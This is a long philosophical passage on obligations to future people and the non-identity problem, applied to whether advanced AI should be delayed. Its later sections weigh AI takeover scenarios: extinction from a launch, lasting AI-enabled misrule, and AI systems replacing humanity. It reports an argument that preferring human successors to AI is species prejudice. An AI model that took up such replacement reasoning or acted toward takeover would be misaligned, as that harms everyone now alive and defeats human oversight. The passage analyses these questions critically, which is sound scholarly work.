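Rahul Kumar (2003), in *Who Can Be Wronged?*, reaches a related conclusion from Scanlon's contractualism. Kumar thinks we test a principle by asking whether someone could reasonably reject it from a general standpoint, such as that of a pedestrian or a patient, instead of asking what each named individual would say. A reckless driver does not need to know who is crossing the road to know that any pedestrian could reject a principle that lets him drive that way. *Navigating Nonidentity* calls this the types-of-persons approach. On this approach, someone wrongs a future person by treating her according to a principle that people of her type could reject.

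Mariette belongs to the type "child who depends on her parents". If people of that type can reject a principle that lets parents risk their children's health to avoid a minor inconvenience, her mother, Mary, has wronged her. Mariette can object that Mary cared too little about the interests of the child she was about to have. This objection does not require Mariette to show that she would otherwise have been better off.

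Kumar's approach can also explain what is wrong with taking a risk that turns out well. In *The Further Future*, Parfit imagines a community that chooses a risky energy policy because it allows a somewhat higher standard of living for two centuries. A catastrophe then kills and injures thousands of people who would not have existed under the safer policy. If the catastrophe had not happened, no one would have fared worse by Hare's test. Kumar could still say that the community wronged later people by gambling with their safety for a small gain, just as a drunk driver wrongs pedestrians he happens to miss.

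Kumar's approach is less helpful when nobody has been careless or cruel. Suppose that Mary can have a child with welfare of 70 now or a different child with welfare of 90 later. Conceiving now is clearly de dicto worse for her child, but it is much less clear that a child with a good life could reject a principle that allows it. Kumar must also decide how specific a type should be. If we describe Mariette as "a child who could exist only if her mother conceived at once", a stricter principle would have prevented anyone of her type from existing, and it is hard to see why she should want that principle. His approach works only if the relevant type is broader.

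### Choosing without knowing who you will be

Jeffrey Reiman (2007), in *Being Fair to Future People*, starts with a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing whether they were rich or poor, talented or untalented. Reiman puts future people behind the veil too. They do not know which particular people they will be, and he argues that they would have no reason to care about that, but would care what their lives will be like, including whether they will be healthy.

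Suppose someone behind the veil of ignorance knows only that she will be Mary's child. Her life will be worth 40 if parents may conceive carelessly and 90 if they must take simple precautions, so she will choose to require the precautions. Learning that she will be Mariette in one case and Marty in the other should not change her mind, because she has no attachment to either.

One may object that Mariette, once born, knows who she is and has every reason to be glad that Mary was careless. Reiman can answer that a rich heir also knows who he is and has every reason to oppose inheritance tax, but the veil is meant to stop people from tailoring principles to suit themselves. The comparison is imperfect, because the heir will exist whether or not the tax passes, whereas the principle about conception determines whether Mariette exists.

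It therefore matters whether the chooser is certain to exist. If she might turn out to be someone who never exists, she has to compare existing with not existing, which many person-affecting theorists think makes no sense. If she is sure to exist, she avoids that comparison, but her choices become strange when the number of people can vary. She would prefer a world of a thousand people at 91 to one of ten billion at 90, since she is certain of a place in either. Reiman's thought experiment is much more convincing about which child Mary should have than about how many people there should be.

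Hare, Kumar and Reiman can all accept that Mariette and Marty are different people. Wolf, in *Do Future Persons Presently Have Alternate Possible Identities?*, argues that our criteria for identity between possible worlds are too vague to support this judgment, and that the same child could be born either impaired or healthy. Mary would then have made Mariette worse off in the ordinary way, and the non-identity problem would disappear. But Mariette and Marty seem as distinct as any two siblings, so an argument that treats them as different people is safer.

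### Is a prospective parent already a parent?

David Wasserman, replying to Hare in 2008, compared prospective parents to a college coach who recruits the healthiest players he can find. The coach has special duties to his players once he recruits them, and he must not recruit anyone too unhealthy to play safely. But if he has a duty to choose the healthiest players, he owes it to the college, the fans or the team, not to the players he chooses. Similarly, once Mariette is born, Mary may owe her a great deal, but that doesn't mean Mary owed it to "her child" to have Marty instead.

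Harrington replies with the example of a swimming coach who works for no institution and trains one athlete at a time. The coach announces a demanding new standard two years in advance. Some swimmers injure themselves trying to meet it and others train harder, so he ends up with a different athlete than he otherwise would have. Harrington argues that the coach should choose the healthiest candidate for the athlete's own sake, because the training will be so hard. This argument is not very convincing. The coach should certainly turn away a swimmer whom the training would injure, but if two candidates would both cope with it, he does not seem to let down "his athlete" by choosing the slightly less healthy one.

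Adoption is a harder case for Hare. A couple who adopt a seriously ill child instead of a healthy one make things de dicto worse for the health of their child, and most of us would admire them for it. Hare can reply that the ill child gains a home, which is a strong de re reason for choosing that child. But suppose both children are sure to find equally good homes. It would still be odd to accuse the couple of failing their child by choosing the ill one. This may be because adoption leaves the number of ill children unchanged, whereas Mary's choice adds one. If that is what matters, the objection to Mary is less about her role as a parent than about the state of the world she brings about.

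Hare's view also has some support in ordinary life. Women who hope to become pregnant take folic acid, give up drinking and save money, and say they do it for their baby. A woman who waits three months to conceive so that she can do these things will almost certainly have a different child than if she hadn't waited. Yet nobody tells her that her efforts cannot be for her baby because they change which baby she has. Parents' concern for their children seems to begin before there is any particular child to be concerned about, and at that stage it can only be de dicto. Wasserman could reply that this concern is admirable but not owed to anyone.

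### What the safety officer really owes

Valentina Urbanek (2010) argues that Hare has misdescribed Tess's job, which is de re after all because Tess is responsible for drivers, not accident victims. Tess cannot promise each driver a year without a crash, but she can make crashes less dangerous for all of them. If every driver has a 1% chance of crashing, and belts reduce the average loss in a crash from 30 points to 10, each driver's expected loss falls from 0.3 to 0.1. Someone who crashes because she stopped to fasten her belt has been unlucky, but Tess still did her a favour by introducing the rule.

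Another example suggests that Urbanek's description is better than Hare's. Suppose that in a year without new rules, 900 people have minor crashes and lose 5 points each, while 100 have serious ones and lose 50 each. The average victim loses 9.5 points. If new brakes prevent all the minor crashes, the average victim loses 50. If Tess's job were to make things de dicto better for accident victims as a group, measured by the average, she would have failed badly, even though she prevented 900 crashes and made none worse. Describing the group as "drivers" avoids this problem.

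Mary's case is different, because no child existed before her choice whose risks she could have reduced. So if Urbanek is right, Tess's case does not support Hare's argument. He could replace her with a planner designing a country's road network for the next 150 years. The plan will affect where people live and whom they meet, so most of the drivers of 2170 would never have existed under a different plan. The planner cannot make any of those drivers safer than they would otherwise have been, but she would be bad at her job if she gave no thought to their safety. This is some evidence that de dicto concern is a normal part of certain jobs, though someone who doubts that Mary owes anything to her future child may also doubt that the planner owes anything to those drivers.

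Urbanek also thinks that if we can make things better for our children de re, doing so takes priority over any de dicto obligation. A father who wants his three children to be better nourished should improve their diet rather than replace them with three healthier ones. Hare would agree, since he appeals to de dicto concern where there is no particular person to guide us. But it does not follow that a strong de dicto concern always gives way to even a slight de re one.

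### Boonin's two ways of making victims better off

David Boonin, who accepts the conclusion of the non-identity argument, objects that "making things better for accident victims" is ambiguous. Suppose Jack has 100 units of health, Jill has 80, and Tess must choose between two policies. Under one, Jack will crash and fall to 90. Under the other, Jill will crash and fall to 75. If Tess should ensure that the victim ends up as healthy as possible, she should let Jack crash, because 90 is more than 75. If she should minimize the harm to the victim, she should let Jill crash, because Jill would lose only 5 units, while Jack would lose 10.

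Boonin thinks Tess clearly should try to reduce harm. Otherwise she could do her job by steering accidents towards healthy people. Urbanek suggests she could do this by making the safest cars so expensive that mainly older drivers buy them, leaving the young and fit to have the serious accidents. But if Mary's job is to reduce harm, she has done nothing wrong, because conceiving Mariette does not harm Mariette and conceiving Marty would not have harmed Marty. To criticize Mary, we have to say she should make sure her child ends up as healthy as possible, and Tess's case does not support such a duty.

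Janet Malek replies that Boonin's argument is circular, because he can say that Mary harms nobody only if he treats Mariette and Marty as two particular people, which is the de re reading. Harrington agrees. But this reply seems too quick, because Tess's duty to reduce harm also depends on how much each particular victim loses, so Boonin applies the same measure to Mary and Tess.

A more promising view is that the measure depends on the job. Tess is responsible for road injuries, not for people's general health, so we should judge her by the injuries. A parent is responsible for her child's whole start in life, so we should judge her by how good that start is. This view also deals with another of Boonin's examples, in which a new doctor has twice as many applicants as she can accept. Making "her patients" as healthy as possible would require her to turn away the sick, but a doctor's job is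 to treat people, so she should take those she can help most.

This answer makes the view more plausible but weakens Hare's argument for it. Tess's case still shows that some jobs involve de dicto concern, but not that anyone should care how well off the person who fits a description will be overall. We have to rely on our beliefs about parents for that. Harrington notes that some people will accept Mary's case as special, while others will complain that Hare has invented an obligation just to get the answer he wants.

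### Is anyone wronged?

Another objection is that de dicto betterness is impersonal ethics under another name. *Human Rights, Harm, and Climate Change Mitigation* (2016) describes impersonal factors as considerations that make an outcome better in some morally relevant respect even though it is not better for any particular person. De dicto betterness seems to fit that description exactly. Mary's waiting is better for "her child", but we cannot name anyone who gains from it. Parfit's claim Q leads to the same conclusion about her case.

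The two views can disagree because Q applies equally to everyone, while a role gives someone special responsibilities. Suppose that if Mary conceives now, her child will have a life worth 40 and a couple elsewhere will have a child with a life worth 85. If Mary waits, her child will have a life worth 90, but her waiting will lead the couple to have a different child, with a life worth 30. If we judge quality of life by the total, Q favours conceiving now, because the two lives would be worth 125 rather than 120. But if a mother should give priority to her own child, Mary has a reason to wait.

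That makes the view partial, but it does not make it person-affecting. A museum curator has a special responsibility for the paintings in her care, but she does not owe it to the paintings. The philosopher Corey Katz explains that narrow person-affecting principles concern duties that we owe to others, so that if we break one, an identifiable individual has a personal complaint against us. The de dicto view can meet part of this standard if it makes three claims:

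- Mary owes her duty to her child, and does not merely have a duty that concerns her child.
- Whoever turns out to be her child can claim what Mary owed.
- If Mary fails in her duty, she wrongs that person, even if she has not made that person worse off than she would otherwise have been.

The complaint belongs to Mariette. Marty has none because, as Pummer puts it, there are no "ghostly" complaints from people we never create. We use Marty's health only to work out what Mary could have done for her child.

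A village race shows how someone might have such a complaint. The organizers promise the winner £100, but they start an hour late for their own convenience, and the delay costs them half the prize money. By then the wind has changed, so Lena wins instead of Omar and receives £50. The delay has made her £50 better off, since she would have lost if the race had started on time. But she can still complain that the organizers owe her the full £100, because they promised it to whoever won.

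The two cases differ because the organizers made a promise to every runner, including Lena, before the race began, while Mary promised Mariette nothing. To treat them alike, we must believe that a person can acquire a claim just by coming to fit a description, even if nobody could have owed her anything beforehand. Kumar explicitly accepts this. Hare's argument about roles does not establish it, because Tess might owe her duty to the state that employs her, just as Wasserman's coach owes his to the college.

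According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Parfit described the person-affecting intuition as the idea that "what is bad must be bad for someone". The de dicto view fits this intuition if "her child" counts as "someone", but not if "someone" must be a particular person who is worse off. Harrington thinks the view is person-affecting, but he admits that an answer in terms of Mariette herself would be better, and he looks for one in theories of harm and rights.

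How we classify the view affects what Mary owes Mariette afterwards, though it may not matter to someone who cares only about whether Mary should wait. If Mary has wronged Mariette, she owes her an apology and perhaps extra help. If she has only failed to do what a prospective parent should, Mariette has no more right to an apology than anyone else.

### Who chooses the description?

Everyone fits countless descriptions, and different descriptions can lead to opposite verdicts. Suppose a woman must choose between two plans for having two children, and no child would exist under both plans.

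| | Plan 1 | Plan 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First child | 40 | 80 |
| Second child | 90 | 60 |

Plan 2 is de dicto better for her first child and for her least happy child (60 instead of 40). Plan 1 is de dicto better for her second child and for her happiest child (90 instead of 80). She could therefore defend either plan by choosing which description to use.

We can rule out many descriptions, such as "the nearest person to my right", because they have nothing to do with anyone's responsibilities. That test does not settle the woman's case, since a mother is responsible for both her first child and her second. But parents of existing children face similar conflicts when they choose a school that suits one child and not the other. We conclude that they have to weigh one child's interests against the other's, not that they have no obligations. The woman should likewise weigh both plans instead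 of choosing the description that suits her.

A more serious worry is that people could choose descriptions that excuse them. Mary might say that her duty is to "the child I conceive this month". If she waits, no child will fit that description, so conceiving now cannot be de dicto worse for that child. The best answer is that Mary does not get to choose the description. Parents have duties to their children because the children are theirs and depend on them, not because they conceived them in a particular month. The reason for the duty determines which description to use. This seems right for parents, whose duties we understand fairly well. It is less helpful when we disagree about why we have a duty or whether we have one at all.

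Someone could also make things de dicto better by changing who fits a description instead of helping anyone. A government could make things de dicto better for "our citizens" by expelling the poor, much as Zsa Zsa keeps her husband young by replacing him. Urbanek's priority for de re obligations rules this out, since the government owes something to the people it would expel. A subtler version, involving people who do not exist yet, is harder to rule out. Suppose that one policy leads to ten billion people in the next generation, half at a welfare level of 80 and half at 40, and another leads to only five billion, all at 80. The average member of the next generation does better under the second policy (80 instead of 60), but nobody does better than the better-off half would under the first. For a single child, we can compare whoever fits the description in each outcome, but for a generation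 we also need a rule for comparing groups of different sizes, and the distinction between de re and de dicto does not supply one.

### Who has a role towards a generation?

Mary's special responsibility comes from being a prospective parent, and Tess's comes from her job. It is less obvious who has a special responsibility for a whole generation. Every member of the next generation will be somebody's child, but a parent's role gives her a special concern only for her own children. Most people alive in 2150 will not be the children of anyone alive today, so explaining what we owe them would require a chain of duties like Howarth's or a role other than parent.

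Governments are better candidates, because some officials are supposed to serve whoever is alive when their work takes effect. A pensions ministry makes rules for people who will retire in 70 years, and a forestry service plants oaks that none of its current staff will live to see fully grown. But a national government's role may cover only the future people of its own country. Having this role also doesn't show that future people's claims are as strong as ours. Floris (2026) points out that writers often assume that distant future people are our moral equals, and argues that these writers have overlooked what this equality is based on.

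An AI developer's role is also unclear. On the most modest view, a developer is like a cot manufacturer, which must make its cots safe for whichever babies sleep in them, including babies whose parents have not met yet. By the same standard, a developer should not release a system that is likely to injure people or help someone oppress them. But a cot manufacturer does not have to give those babies the best possible lives, and a developer with a similar role would not either.

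A developer that builds systems to run much of the economy and government takes on more responsibility than a cot manufacturer does. It is closer to someone writing a constitution, whom we expect to consider everyone who will live under it. The developer has this responsibility even if nobody appointed it, just as a passenger who seizes the wheel of a ship becomes responsible for everyone on board, whoever they are. Extending the idea of a role in this way is reasonable, but Hare's examples do not establish it, since parents and safety officers have recognized duties and the passenger has simply taken control. An official who regulates AI is much more like Tess, and a legislature could remove any doubt about her role by making the interests of later generations part of her job description.

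## Whether obligations to whoever will exist support delay

We assume here that governments and AI developers owe something to the next generation, whoever they turn out to be, to see what would follow for the timing of advanced AI. The objections to such de dicto obligations still stand. Hare's argument concerns parents and safety officers, and its application to AI is our own.

### Misrule, misery and extinction

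Suppose that a hasty launch in 2030 would lead to lasting misrule and that a delay would prevent it. The lives of the people alive in 2100 would be worth 40 each after the hasty launch and 90 each after the delay. Almost nobody would exist in both cases, but there would be people alive in 2100 either way, and their lives would be worth 50 less each after the hasty launch. The hasty launch is therefore worse de dicto for "the people alive in 2100", meaning whoever fits that description. This counts against haste even though almost nobody born under the misrule could have had a better life.

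The case against haste is also stronger the longer the regime lasts, because obligations to whoever is alive in 2200 are separate from obligations to whoever is alive in 3000, and each adds to the case. Howarth's duties to living children could not explain why a million years of misrule is so much worse than a century.

Outcome C also counts against haste, and more heavily for someone with a de dicto concern than on the asymmetry alone. If lives in 2100 are worth minus 20, the shortfall per person is 20 compared with non-existence and 110 compared with the lives people would have had after a delay. Someone with a de dicto concern uses the second comparison.

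In Outcome A, everyone dies in 2030, so there are no people in 2100 who could fare worse. For the same reason, the view allows Mary to have no children without failing her child. As Thornley puts it, declining to create a happy person looks like a victimless crime. On this view, the victims of extinction are the eight billion people it kills, not the people who would have been born later.

De dicto concern does apply if extinction is slow. In an earlier example, an AI launched in 2030 seems safe and then kills everyone in 2040, including children who would never have been born without the launch. Children would also be born in the 2030s if the launch were delayed, but they would not die at nine or younger. So we can object to the launch on behalf of the children of the 2030s, whoever they are, which a narrow view could not do.

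Judging a launch only by how the next generation can expect to fare, if there is one, leaves out sudden extinction. This has the awkward result that a launch can count as better because its failures are deadly. Suppose a launch has an 80% chance of leading to lives worth 90 and a 20% chance of leading to misrule, with lives worth 40. The people of 2100 can expect lives worth 80 on average. If failure would kill everyone instead, there will be people in 2100 only if the launch succeeds, so their average rises to 90.

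A defender can reject this averaging and say that extinction is neither better nor worse for the next generation. That removes the false improvement, but it also leaves one fewer objection to the launch. The defender then needs another reason why the deadly launch is worse, such as the deaths of people now alive or their wish for humanity to continue.

To honour a de dicto obligation to future people, we would have to use a delay both for alignment research and to limit what anyone in control of advanced AI could do with it. Alignment research aims to make AI do what its owners intend, and the owners may intend to rule everybody else. If ten years of research turned every launch that would have killed us into one that produced a comfortable dictatorship, most people alive today would probably be better off. But the people of 2100 would have a complaint that nobody would have had if we had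 died out.

### Can the obligation be extended to extinction?

The simplest way to close the gap is to score the next generation at zero if it never exists. The people of 2100 would then lose all 90 points if humanity went extinct. But it is hard to see why a child who is never born should not also score zero. A couple who decided against a third child would be depriving "our third child" of a good life, and they would need a reason for stopping at two. Most people who find de dicto obligations attractive want to avoid that conclusion. They could say that governments must secure a next generation although couples need not, but this duty to have successors would be an extra assumption, since it does not follow from a duty to treat successors well.

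A more promising idea is that we owe something to humanity itself, which exists now and would suffer a loss by dying out. The trustees of an old school have a comparable duty. If they close the school out of laziness, they have clearly failed in that duty, even though there will be no future pupils who are badly taught as a result.

It is hard to say whom they have failed. The founders gave money so that the school would last, present pupils may need it next year, and former pupils care about it. All these people exist or did exist. If we leave them out and say that the school has a claim of its own, we seem to care more about an institution than about anyone in it, like a nationalist who would sacrifice all his countrymen to preserve the nation. The comparison with the school therefore supports a duty to keep humanity going for the sake of past and present people who wanted it to continue.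 That duty may be a good reason to avoid extinction, but it is not owed to whoever will exist.

We could also appeal to "the last generation", a description that somebody will fit whatever happens, but nobody is responsible for the last generation as such, any more than for whoever is nearest on their right. Extinction in 2030 could be de dicto worse for the last generation. If AI kills everyone then, we are the last generation and we die violently, whereas if humanity survives, the last generation may live millions of years from now and die in comfort. But relying on this comparison would make the verdict on a launch in 2030 depend on how comfortably our most distant descendants die.

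None of these attempts succeeds without adding a new duty or changing whom we owe it to.

### Could AI systems be the next generation?

Some opponents of delay argue that we should think of AI successors as we do the next generation of humans. An asteroid that killed everyone would end civilization, they say, whereas AI systems that took over might continue it and spread to other stars. They add that everyone alive today would eventually die and leave the world to strangers even without AI, so replacement by AI may not be much worse. On this argument, if the AI systems have good lives, preferring human successors is a prejudice in favour of our own species.

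People who argue this way accept that AI killing everyone now alive would be terrible. They deny only that losing later human generations must make the disaster much worse. To show how little people care about the species as such, they offer a choice between two futures. In the first, everyone alive enjoys a hundred years of utopia and dies painlessly, and then conscious aliens settle the world. In the second, everyone alive has two hellish years and dies in pain, and then a completely different set of humans takes over.

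Most of us would surely choose the utopia. But that future gives living people 98 more years and far better lives. The choice shows that there are some sacrifices people would not make for the survival of the species. It is little evidence of whether they would give up a year of life for it.

A common reply is that we do not know whether AI systems will have any welfare. A system can pursue a goal without feeling anything, as a thermostat does in a very simple way. Opponents of delay answer that companies have strong commercial reasons to build AI systems that act increasingly like people and have complicated preferences, and that the argument requires only that a large number of these systems matter morally. But if a preference counts only when someone feels satisfied or frustrated, systems built for commercial reasons may not have any preferences that count, even if they act like people.

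Another reply is that our grandchildren will share much of our nature and culture, so they will probably look after most of what we value, while AI systems may not. The difference is a matter of degree, because AI systems learn from human writing and their developers shape them. It is also a reason for us to prefer human successors, which an impartial utilitarian may not accept.

The reply that appeals most directly to obligation is that each generation inherited laws, knowledge and institutions from people who expected it to pass them on. On this view, we are not entitled to give them to anyone we like.

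Whether AI systems can count as the next generation depends on why we owe that generation anything. If the reason is that our choices will determine how its members' lives go and they cannot yet speak for themselves, AI systems with welfare would qualify, maybe more clearly than our great-grandchildren, since developers design the systems' minds as well as their circumstances. AI systems would have a weaker claim if the reason is that the next generation is entitled to an inheritance from its ancestors.

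Whether or not AI systems count as the next generation, that generation has no objection to flourishing AI systems that replace us. If the systems count, the next generation fares well. If only humans count, there is no next generation, so obligations to it don't rule out this outcome, just as they don't rule out outcome A. The Zsa Zsa objection does not help either, because human generations that never exist have not lost a place they once held. The strongest objections to such a takeover are those of the people it kills.

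In other circumstances, counting AI systems as part of the next generation can strengthen the case against haste. If our AI successors are conscious and miserable, the next generation is much worse off than it could have been. But when humans and AI systems both exist, and we owe something to both, we should consider how each group fares. If a launch left ten billion humans in servitude to a trillion contented machines, the next generation's average welfare would be high despite the humans' servitude.

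### How many generations must benefit?

Even if the next generation has a claim to a delay, the burden of it falls on people alive today. The following example is this report's own and uses made-up numbers.

Suppose a delay lowers the welfare of each person alive today by 10 units, net of any extra safety it gives her, and cuts the chance of outcome B from 20% to 15%. Lives under B are worth 40 units each, and lives in a well-run world are worth 90. Each later person then gains an expected 2.5 units, which is 5% of the 50-unit difference. If every later generation is as large as the present population, each generation gains a quarter of what living people lose, so the gains offset the loss after four generations. If we give later people one-tenth of the weight of living people, this takes 40 generations.

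The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Generations needed to break even |
|---|---|
| Original example | 4 |
| Later people count for one-tenth as much | 40 |
| The delay cuts the risk only to 19% | 20 |
| Misrule has a 10% chance of ending with each generation | 5 |
| Misrule has a 30% chance of ending with each generation | never |

In the last row, the expected gains shrink so quickly that they total at most 8.3 units. Later people's interests justify this delay only if the dictatorship has less than a 25% chance of ending with each generation. The argument therefore depends on the word "lasting" in the definition of outcome B. Dictatorships have usually fallen sooner or later, and someone who expects an AI-run one to last two or three generations should not accept this delay for the sake of later people, but someone who thinks automated policing would make it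 almost impossible to overthrow should accept it readily.

Giving people less weight the later they live has the same effect as expecting the regime to fall. If a generation lasts 30 years and weight falls by 1% a year, each generation counts for about 74% as much as the one before. The total gains then level off just below 10 units, and the delay never breaks even.

The long-term effects of our choices are also hard to predict. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* points out that almost nobody would accept a ruinous war because someone had calculated that it would bring enormous benefits over the next billion years. The paper argues that people reject such arguments because we cannot predict that far ahead, not because they are callous about posterity. This is a good objection to astronomical calculations, but it has much less force over four generations, or about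 120 years, since the United States constitution has shaped American politics for longer than that. Few people could honestly claim to foresee the effects of their choices over forty generations, or 1,200 years.

The drop from 20% to 15% must also be net of any risk the delay adds. Bostrom wrote that a large nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a general breakdown of order during a delay could be devastating for people even if humanity later recovered. The same events could leave the next generation poor and badly governed. A pause might also let more countries and companies catch up, so that several were ready to launch when it ended. That could prevent any one of them from ruling the world, or it could start a war between them. Supporters of a strict pause reply that nobody would catch up if research stopped, but stopping research would require a much more intrusive agreement, with its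 own risk of misrule. If the delay raised the chance of outcome B, obligations to later people would count against delaying.

Finally, the example adds up small gains to many people. Someone who instead compares individuals one at a time will see that each living person loses 10 and no later person gains more than 2.5, and the number of generations will make no difference to her.

### Children born while the world waits

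Obligations to whoever will exist also strengthen the case for speed. An early launch would not have saved Jonah, the boy born in 2050 who died of leukaemia during a delay, because he would never have existed. But there would still have been children in the 2050s, and after a successful early launch they would not have died of leukaemia. The delay is therefore worse de dicto for the health of the children of the 2050s, whoever they turn out to be. Anyone who opposes haste because of obligations to Mira's generation has to accept that the same reasoning, applied to Jonah's, counts against delay.

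If the danger of an early launch is sudden extinction, obligations to the children of the following decade support only launching early. Those children will exist only if the launch goes well, in which case they grow up with the new medicine. If the danger is misrule, they could also gain from a delay, since after a bad launch they would live under the regime for most of their lives.

Still, far fewer people have Jonah's complaint than could have Mira's. By 2100, people will have had the cures for decades whether the launch was in 2030 or 2040, so a temporary delay makes little difference to their health. Misrule, however, might affect everyone born afterwards. Most children born during a ten-year delay would also survive it and benefit from the medicine as adults.

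About 1.3 billion children would be born during a ten-year delay, roughly 16% of the number of people alive now. Suppose we add them to the example, and each loses 10 units by waiting, as living people do, and gains 2.5 from the lower chance of misrule. The 10 units probably overstate their loss, because they are so young. With them included, the delay breaks even during the fifth generation instead of at the end of the fourth.

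A permanent ban is different because it puts every later generation in Jonah's position. With an immediate launch, later people have an 80% chance of lives worth 90 and a 20% chance of lives worth 40, which gives an expected value of 80. A ban is better for them only if ordinary life without advanced AI would be worth more than 80. If it would be worth 60, the ban is worse for all of them, even though it guarantees that nobody ever lives under an AI-run dictatorship.

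### Two kinds of sacrifice in Bostrom's model

As an earlier section explained, one of Bostrom's readers calculated that people who gave up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations would wait 11 years instead of eight months. This difference might seem to show how much obligations to later people can lengthen a delay.

The same reader also considered people who would give up half their life expectancy. These people would wait at least 28 years for every starting risk and rate of progress in Bostrom's main table. They could still expect more than 349 years of life if the risk started at 50%, and more than 550 if it started at 20% or less. By this report's calculation, if the risk started at 20% and fell by a tenth each year, they would wait about 38 years, and the risk at launch would be under 0.5%.

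Those averages obscure the harm to people who would not survive the wait. On the model's assumptions, more than 60% of the people now alive would die during the 38 years, while the survivors could expect to live for over a thousand years.

More importantly, the danger in the model is that a launch kills everyone, and obligations to whoever will exist do not cover that outcome. Somebody who makes either sacrifice is acting on a wish for humanity to continue, or on the belief that it is good for more happy people to exist. The results are evidence of how far such concerns can lengthen a delay, but not of what we owe to the next generation if there is one.

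To test that, this report replaces extinction with misrule in the basic model and keeps Bostrom's death rates and rate of safety progress. People live just as long after a failed launch as after a successful one, but each year of life is worth only four-ninths as much, matching the 40 and 90 of the earlier example. A 20% chance of misrule is then about as bad for a living person as an 11% chance of death. The model favours an immediate launch when the chance of death is below 19%, so people who care only about themselves should want to launch immediately.

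With a ten-year delay, the average living person would lose the equivalent of about 188 good years out of 1,244. Each later person would gain about 101, because the chance of misrule would fall from 20% to 7%. Two later generations of equal size would be enough to justify the delay.

A more realistic death rate changes the result considerably. If 1% of living people die each year instead of 2.5%, a ten-year delay takes only about 17 good years from each of them, while each later person still gains 101. The gains to later people would then justify the delay over an immediate launch even if the next generation were much smaller than ours, or if we gave its members only a fifth of the weight we give ourselves.

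This depends on the chance of misrule falling by 10% a year. Researchers can test whether a safety technique works on a given system, but nobody has a comparable way to measure whether a society has become less likely to fall under permanent tyranny. Ten years of politics could easily make such tyranny more likely.

### People we can name

A woman with incurable cancer can ask why she should die for the sake of people who can be described only as "whoever is alive in 2100". At recent death rates, allowing for an ageing population, 600 to 700 million people would die during a ten-year delay, including some who already know they are dying.

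We often give priority to people we can identify. Suppose a miner is trapped underground, and rescuing him would use up the money for a new ventilation system. The system would reduce the risk of death for each of 1,000 miners by half a percentage point, saving about five lives. Many people would rescue the trapped man. One defence of this choice is that he faces certain death, whereas each of the others could complain of at most half a percentage point of added risk. The philosopher Johann Frick has defended discounting each person's complaint in this way, according to how likely that person is, before we act, to be harmed.

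By the same reasoning, the woman with cancer has a far stronger complaint against delaying AI than anyone in 2100 could have against haste. She may lose centuries of life, while each of them faces five percentage points of extra risk of having a life that is still worth living. They are also in a weaker position than the other miners, who exist now and would each be safer with the ventilation system. A delay would not make any particular person safer in 2100, because it changes who will exist then. So someone who gives the unidentified miners the same weight as the trapped one could still hesitate to give that weight to people identified only as whoever will exist in 2100.

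But there are limits to how much we should do for people we can name. If a treatment would save ten dying patients this year but contaminate a town's only well for two centuries, leaving everyone who drank from it in chronic pain, the town should refuse it. This holds even if the treatment would change who was born there, so that the later residents who suffered would never have existed had the town refused. A mayor could not justify accepting the treatment on the grounds that he had met the patients but not the people who would live there in the next century.

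The example supports refusing when the harm to later people is severe, nearly certain and very widespread. It gives less support to a delay that reduces the chance of a merely disappointing future by one or two percentage points.

The contrast between named and unnamed people is also less sharp for AI than for the mine. A delay would harm a healthy man who will die in a car crash in 2036, but nobody can identify him in 2030. Most of the 600 to 700 million are in this position to some degree. An early launch also might not save the people closest to death. Bostrom notes that new treatments from AI short of superintelligence would have to pass long clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. Superintelligence would presumably shorten that process, but perhaps not enough for someone with a month to live. The special claim of identifiable people therefore belongs mainly to patients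 with a few years left, whose disease would kill them during the delay and whom a cure could reach in time.

A government could exempt safe medical AI from the delay and also let those patients try experimental drugs sooner. Likewise, the town that refuses the treatment should spend what it can on a different one.

### Uncertainty between moral views

A person may read all these arguments and still not know whether only living people count, whether we owe anything to whoever will exist, or whether it is simply good for more happy people to exist, but she has to decide whether to support a delay anyway.

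Someone unsure whether the person-affecting view is true could multiply what is at stake on each view by how likely she thinks that view is. *It's Good to Create Happy People* argues that if the person-affecting view is false, avoiding extinction is extremely important, because the future could contain 10^52 people or more. It also cites an estimate by Greaves and William MacAskill that each dollar spent on reducing existential risk adds ten billion people to the expected future population. If she thinks there is a 1% chance that creating happy people is good, the expected gain is still equivalent to 10^50 lives, which far outweighs the interests of eight billion living people and any obligation to the next few generations.

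This would settle the question in favour of safety almost at once, but it would let a view she considers 99% likely to be wrong decide everything because it involves the largest numbers. The multiplication also assumes that one unit of value on the impersonal view is worth the same as one unit on a person-affecting view, and there is no agreed way to convert between them. Someone who thinks morality is about what we owe to particular people thinks a possible person's happiness gives us no reason at all to create him, rather than a weak one.

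The method is less troubling when the stakes are closer. Suppose she is 10% confident that we owe as much to whoever will exist as to living people, and otherwise thinks that only living people count. This has the same effect as giving later people one-tenth the weight of living people, so the delay in the break-even example would need 40 generations to be worthwhile. If she is 50% confident, it would need eight.

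When Kulveit criticized Bostrom's paper for counting only people alive today, Bostrom suggested another approach, replying that such a view might be "a caucus in a 'moral parliament'". In this imagined assembly, each moral view has seats in proportion to how plausible we find it, and the delegates bargain with one another before voting. Delegates for a view with 1% of the seats cannot dictate the result just by claiming that the stakes are enormous, but they can trade their support on other matters for what they care about most.

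One reader joked that a faction had staged a coup in Bostrom's moral parliament, because the paper gives so little attention to other moral views. Häggström also found the paper's exclusive focus on living people very uncharacteristic of Bostrom. Another reader asked whether a parliament that gave person-affecting views only some of the seats would recommend similar timing, a question the paper does not try to answer.

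The delegates could all support, for example, a two-year pause if it cut the risk of extinction from 15% to 5%, made a seizure of power less likely and let medical research continue. Delegates for people alive today want medicine soon and do not want to die in a failed launch. Delegates for whoever will exist want safeguards against permanent misrule, and have no special objection to extinction. Impersonal delegates care most that humanity, or something equally valuable, survives. As the earlier estimates showed, living people would gain from this pause even if nobody else counted.

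The delegates would find it much harder to agree on a 30-year pause. Delegates for the impersonal view would accept it even for a tiny reduction in extinction risk. Delegates for the living would want a very large reduction, and those for later generations would want to know whether the body enforcing the pause was likely to become a tyranny. The outcome would depend on how many seats each group had and what else they could trade.

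A parliament includes no rule for allocating seats. Someone who finds it obvious that only existing people matter will give the other views almost no seats and reach results close to Bostrom's calculations. The bargaining also becomes less fair if the delegates expect the decision to come up again. If delegates for the living agreed to wait in 2030, they would represent a different and mostly younger electorate in 2040, and might well agree to wait again.
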